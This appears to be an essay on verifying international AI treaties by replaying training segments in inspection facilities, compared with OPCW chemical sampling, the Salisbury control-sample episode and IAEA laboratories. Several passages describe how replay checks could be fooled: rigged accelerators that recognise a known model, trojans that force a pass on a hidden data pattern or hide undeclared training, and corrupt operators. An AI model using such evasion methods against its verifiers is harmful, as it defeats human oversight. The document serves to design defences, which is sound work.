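In the United States, the agency that controls chip exports also accompanies chemical inspectors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) describes how inspectors divide each sample into eight parts. All of them have a rough counterpart in replay:

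| Parts | What happens to them | Counterpart in replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The inspected state keeps it | The developer's original files |
| 1 | Both sides hold it together | A sealed copy on the site, with a hash that both sides know |
| 2 | Inspectors use them on-site | A copy for a replay facility in the data center |
| 4 | Both sides reserve them for outside laboratories | Encrypted copies for replay facilities elsewhere |

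A checkpoint is much easier to share among laboratories than a chemical sample, because every copy is identical and anyone with the hash can confirm this. Two scoops of soil may contain different amounts of a chemical, testing uses the soil up, and some chemicals break down in storage. Timperley and Forman, with other scientific advisers to the OPCW, list the main breakdown products so that laboratories can recognize them in old samples.

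Chemical companies also have secrets to protect, so the inspectors' software compares a sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and displays only the one they are looking for. In replay, a pass-or-fail verdict similarly protects a developer's secrets. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says it will generally propose that the company first test material from the same sampling point, with American officials present, to prepare for any surprises. A developer could likewise rerun a segment in its own data center before the replay facility did.

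### The control sample in the Salisbury case

On March 4, 2018, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement, and asked the OPCW for help. The organization's experts took samples and sent them to four designated laboratories, which confirmed the identity of the nerve agent. DW reported that the Soviet Union had developed it.

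On April 14, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he had obtained confidential results from one of the laboratories, in Spiez, Switzerland. He said the results showed BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people, and a substance used to make it. PBS reported that he also said that the United States, Britain and other NATO countries had kept BZ in their arsenals, and that Russia and the Soviet Union had never developed it.

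A spokesman for the Spiez laboratory said its contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons. The OPCW had already refused a Russian request to name the laboratories involved.

Four days after Lavrov's statement, the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, told member states that the organization's own laboratory had put the BZ ingredient into a *control sample*, which it sent out to check the quality of the work. Two laboratories correctly found and reported it. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), the ingredient had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury, and the laboratories had found no other chemical. The head of the OPCW's laboratory also gave members a technical briefing, but the organization withheld the full laboratory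 reports to protect the identity of those who had done the work.

Russia didn't accept this. Its foreign ministry was still expressing skepticism the next day, according to The Moscow Times (2018).

The control worked as chemists intended, but it also gave Lavrov a misleading detail to quote. The OPCW could only give members its word about what it had put in the control. A replay body could prove what its controls contained. Before sending out any segments, it could list the controls, hash the list together with a long random number, and give the hash to every member. If somebody later presented a failed control as evidence of cheating, the body could publish the list and the number, and anyone could check that the list existed before the replay. This wouldn't persuade a government that had decided not to believe the result, but it would make the accusation harder to sustain among other governments.

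### What would a control look like in replay?

As a control, the treaty body can give a replay facility a training record that it knows to be false. The facility should report a mismatch. If it reports a match, there is a problem with its machines or its staff.

The control has to look like a real sample. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a report from Lawrence Livermore, one of the American designated laboratories, describes a weakness in the OPCW's tests at the time. The laboratory being tested knew which container was the blank, the one without the added chemicals, whereas real samples arrived as three unlabeled containers holding a sample, a control and a blank. An Open-1B segment would have a similar weakness as a control, because a rigged machine could recognize the famous public model and calculate correctly only for that model.

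The best way to disguise a test might be to build it from the inspected party's own files. The small trusted device in Cankaya's design could replace some of the declared data with other text before passing it to the accelerator, while keeping the declared result unchanged. The replay should then fail. The parties would have to agree on this in advance, since the altered data wouldn't match the developer's hash. If the facility allowed a tolerance, the device would have to replace enough data to push the replayed result outside it.

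This kind of control could catch a trojan that other tests miss, such as one that makes the facility's comparison always pass when the developer's data contains a hidden pattern. The altered segment keeps most of the developer's data, and if it still contains the pattern, it will pass when it should fail, which exposes the trojan. But the control would miss a trojan that carries out undeclared training hidden in the data. That trojan would do the same with the altered data, and the result would differ from the declared one, as it would on a machine without a trojan.

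Controls also would not catch a corrupt operator who knew which segment to approve, because that person could handle all the controls honestly and falsify one verdict. Sending the same segment to a second laboratory is a better defense.

### Two laboratories with different chips

The OPCW's rule of using at least two laboratories works well partly because the OPCW has many to choose from. With four suspended, 25 remain, which makes 300 possible pairs. If the director-general picked two at random, a state with two laboratories would have a 1 in 300 chance of having both chosen.

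A replay network would have fewer laboratories to choose from for any one chip. If only three laboratories had Ascend machines and two of them were under Chinese influence, a random pair would be those two one time in three. The treaty body could choose from all its laboratories if they could replay an Ascend run on other chips, using an emulator or an agreed arithmetic. Without either, laboratories with other chips would have to accept results within a tolerance, and two honest laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on a borderline segment.

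Chemists have less trouble with borderline results. The OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* describes the analysis as mainly qualitative, so the laboratory has to identify a chemical but not measure its exact amount. Two instruments can give slightly different readings and still identify the same nerve agent. An exact replay has the same advantage because two hashes either match or don't.

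Parallel testing can also include a government that distrusts the main laboratory. China banned Japanese seafood in 2023 after Japan began releasing treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. Chinese scientists later joined the IAEA's sampling of seawater near the plant and tested samples in their own laboratories. China partly lifted the ban in June 2025 but stopped the imports again that November during a dispute over Taiwan.

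### Using the developer's own accelerators

Chemical inspectors may ask to use the inspected site's instruments, and the inspected state must help as far as it can. American officials list the company's own equipment, the inspectors' instruments and a US Army mobile laboratory as the three options for on-site analysis.

A replay facility has a stronger reason to borrow the developer's equipment, because those accelerators are the most likely to reproduce the original rounding. The arrangement could be modeled on Rokkasho. The developer would set aside a few racks in its data center, and staff from the treaty body and the national AI office would jointly run them. The inspectors would choose the segments and hash the files, and the weights would stay in the building.

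But these inspectors would be checking a developer with chips that the developer had owned, whereas Rokkasho's chemists don't have to measure plutonium with parts taken from the plant. The inspectors would need to repeat some of the replays on machines from another source, perhaps with a slow emulator. If replays on the developer's chips wrongly pass 3 segments out of 60, repeating 6 of the 60 at random gives a 28 percent chance of finding at least one of them. With 20 repeats the chance is 71 percent. That might be enough to deter a developer with a lot to lose, though inspectors looking for a single planted backdoor would have to repeat far more.

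Kikuchi and colleagues, who work for JNFL, worry that the Rokkasho laboratory might have to close while the plant is running. Inspectors would then need another way to analyze a steady stream of samples. If a replay facility had to close, it could catch up after reopening, provided the developer had kept its checkpoints. The delay would matter only if the treaty required a verdict before the developer could release a model.

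### A checkpoint is worth stealing whole

Theft would matter more for a checkpoint than for a wipe sample from a nuclear plant, because a stolen checkpoint is a working model. A wipe may hold less material than a single human cell, so a thief could learn something from it but couldn't use it to make nuclear fuel. Keeping four reserve copies of a checkpoint for outside laboratories would add four places where it could be stolen.

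The United States wouldn't accept that risk even for chemicals. The American law implementing the chemical treaty forbids sending any sample from an American site to a laboratory abroad. The treaty requires two designated laboratories, and the United States has exactly two, so both would have to analyze an American sample. If the OPCW suspended either, inspectors couldn't get an outside analysis without breaking either the American law or the treaty's two-laboratory rule. A government with such a ban is unlikely to send its best model abroad. Laboratories from several countries might instead have to install their machines in the developer's data center, as in Cankaya's design.

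Anonymous coding would also be difficult. The IAEA can put a bar code on a bottle, but an expert could identify a model's developer from its size, vocabulary and training data, and the files might contain the company's name. The facility could hide the files from its staff, which would make it harder to pressure a particular technician. The accelerators would still have to process them, however, so a rigged chip might detect its owner's model. The choice of machine also gives away some information, since a technician who receives a job for an Ascend cluster can guess that the developer is probably Chinese.

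The OPCW doesn't say which of its laboratories worked on a case, which makes it harder for governments to put pressure on them. It would be hard to keep the names of replay laboratories secret in the same way if only two in the world had the right chips.

### Instruments that last for decades

The Seibersdorf laboratory can test samples from every country with one set of instruments, because uranium has the same isotopes whether it comes from Brazil or Japan. The instruments don't have to resemble the plants being checked, and the same reference materials can test instruments from any manufacturer. By contrast, matched replay needs a separate cluster for each type of chip the parties use.

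Chemistry laboratories also go out of date slowly. The nuclear material laboratory at Seibersdorf used the same building from the 1970s until a new one replaced it in the 2010s. One of the IAEA's most powerful instruments, which identifies single particles of uranium, entered service in 2011. If a replay laboratory took as long to qualify as an IAEA laboratory, some of its chips could be out of date before it received its first real segment.

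At $30,000 a chip, the 15 clusters of 256 chips in the earlier example would cost about $115 million, not much more than the IAEA's €80 million expansion at Seibersdorf. But the IAEA can spread its costs over decades, while a replay body would have to keep buying new clusters. If it relied on voluntary contributions, as the IAEA does for much of its new technology, it would have to ask for chips from the few governments whose developers it inspected. The replay body would also need export permission, perhaps through a license exception like the IAEA's.

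The workload could also be too large for a traditional laboratory. The IAEA collects 600 wipes a year, and an inspector who replays 60 segments from each training run would reach that number after ten runs. Most of the work would be automatic, but somebody would have to follow up every mismatch.

Qualifying the laboratory once and each new cluster separately could shorten the approval process. The laboratory would keep its status, as OPCW-designated laboratories do, as long as its staff and procedures passed regular tests. A new cluster would only have to reproduce a set of known segments and pass the tampering checks, which could still take a long time.

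### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers ten ways to detect forbidden training or data centers, from satellite images to reports from the chips themselves. In one of them, international inspectors visit AI developers, interview staff, audit documents and training transcripts, and perhaps review code. A replay laboratory would fit well into this plan, because auditors can't tell from a transcript alone whether the training happened as described. Wasil and colleagues leave open what powers an international inspection body should have, how it should make decisions and how states should share control of it.

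*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, comes closer to proposing an AI counterpart to Seibersdorf. In one of its schemes, governments install simple, special-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centers. They also build a separate data center that can run computations on secret files without revealing them. All sides have checked this center's machines and code. It could replay training segments.

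Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules about data-center computations today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate deliberately uses pessimistic assumptions, including that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover it. The IAEA needs up to five years to qualify one more laboratory for environmental samples, even though the instruments already exist and staff at the other laboratories can offer guidance.
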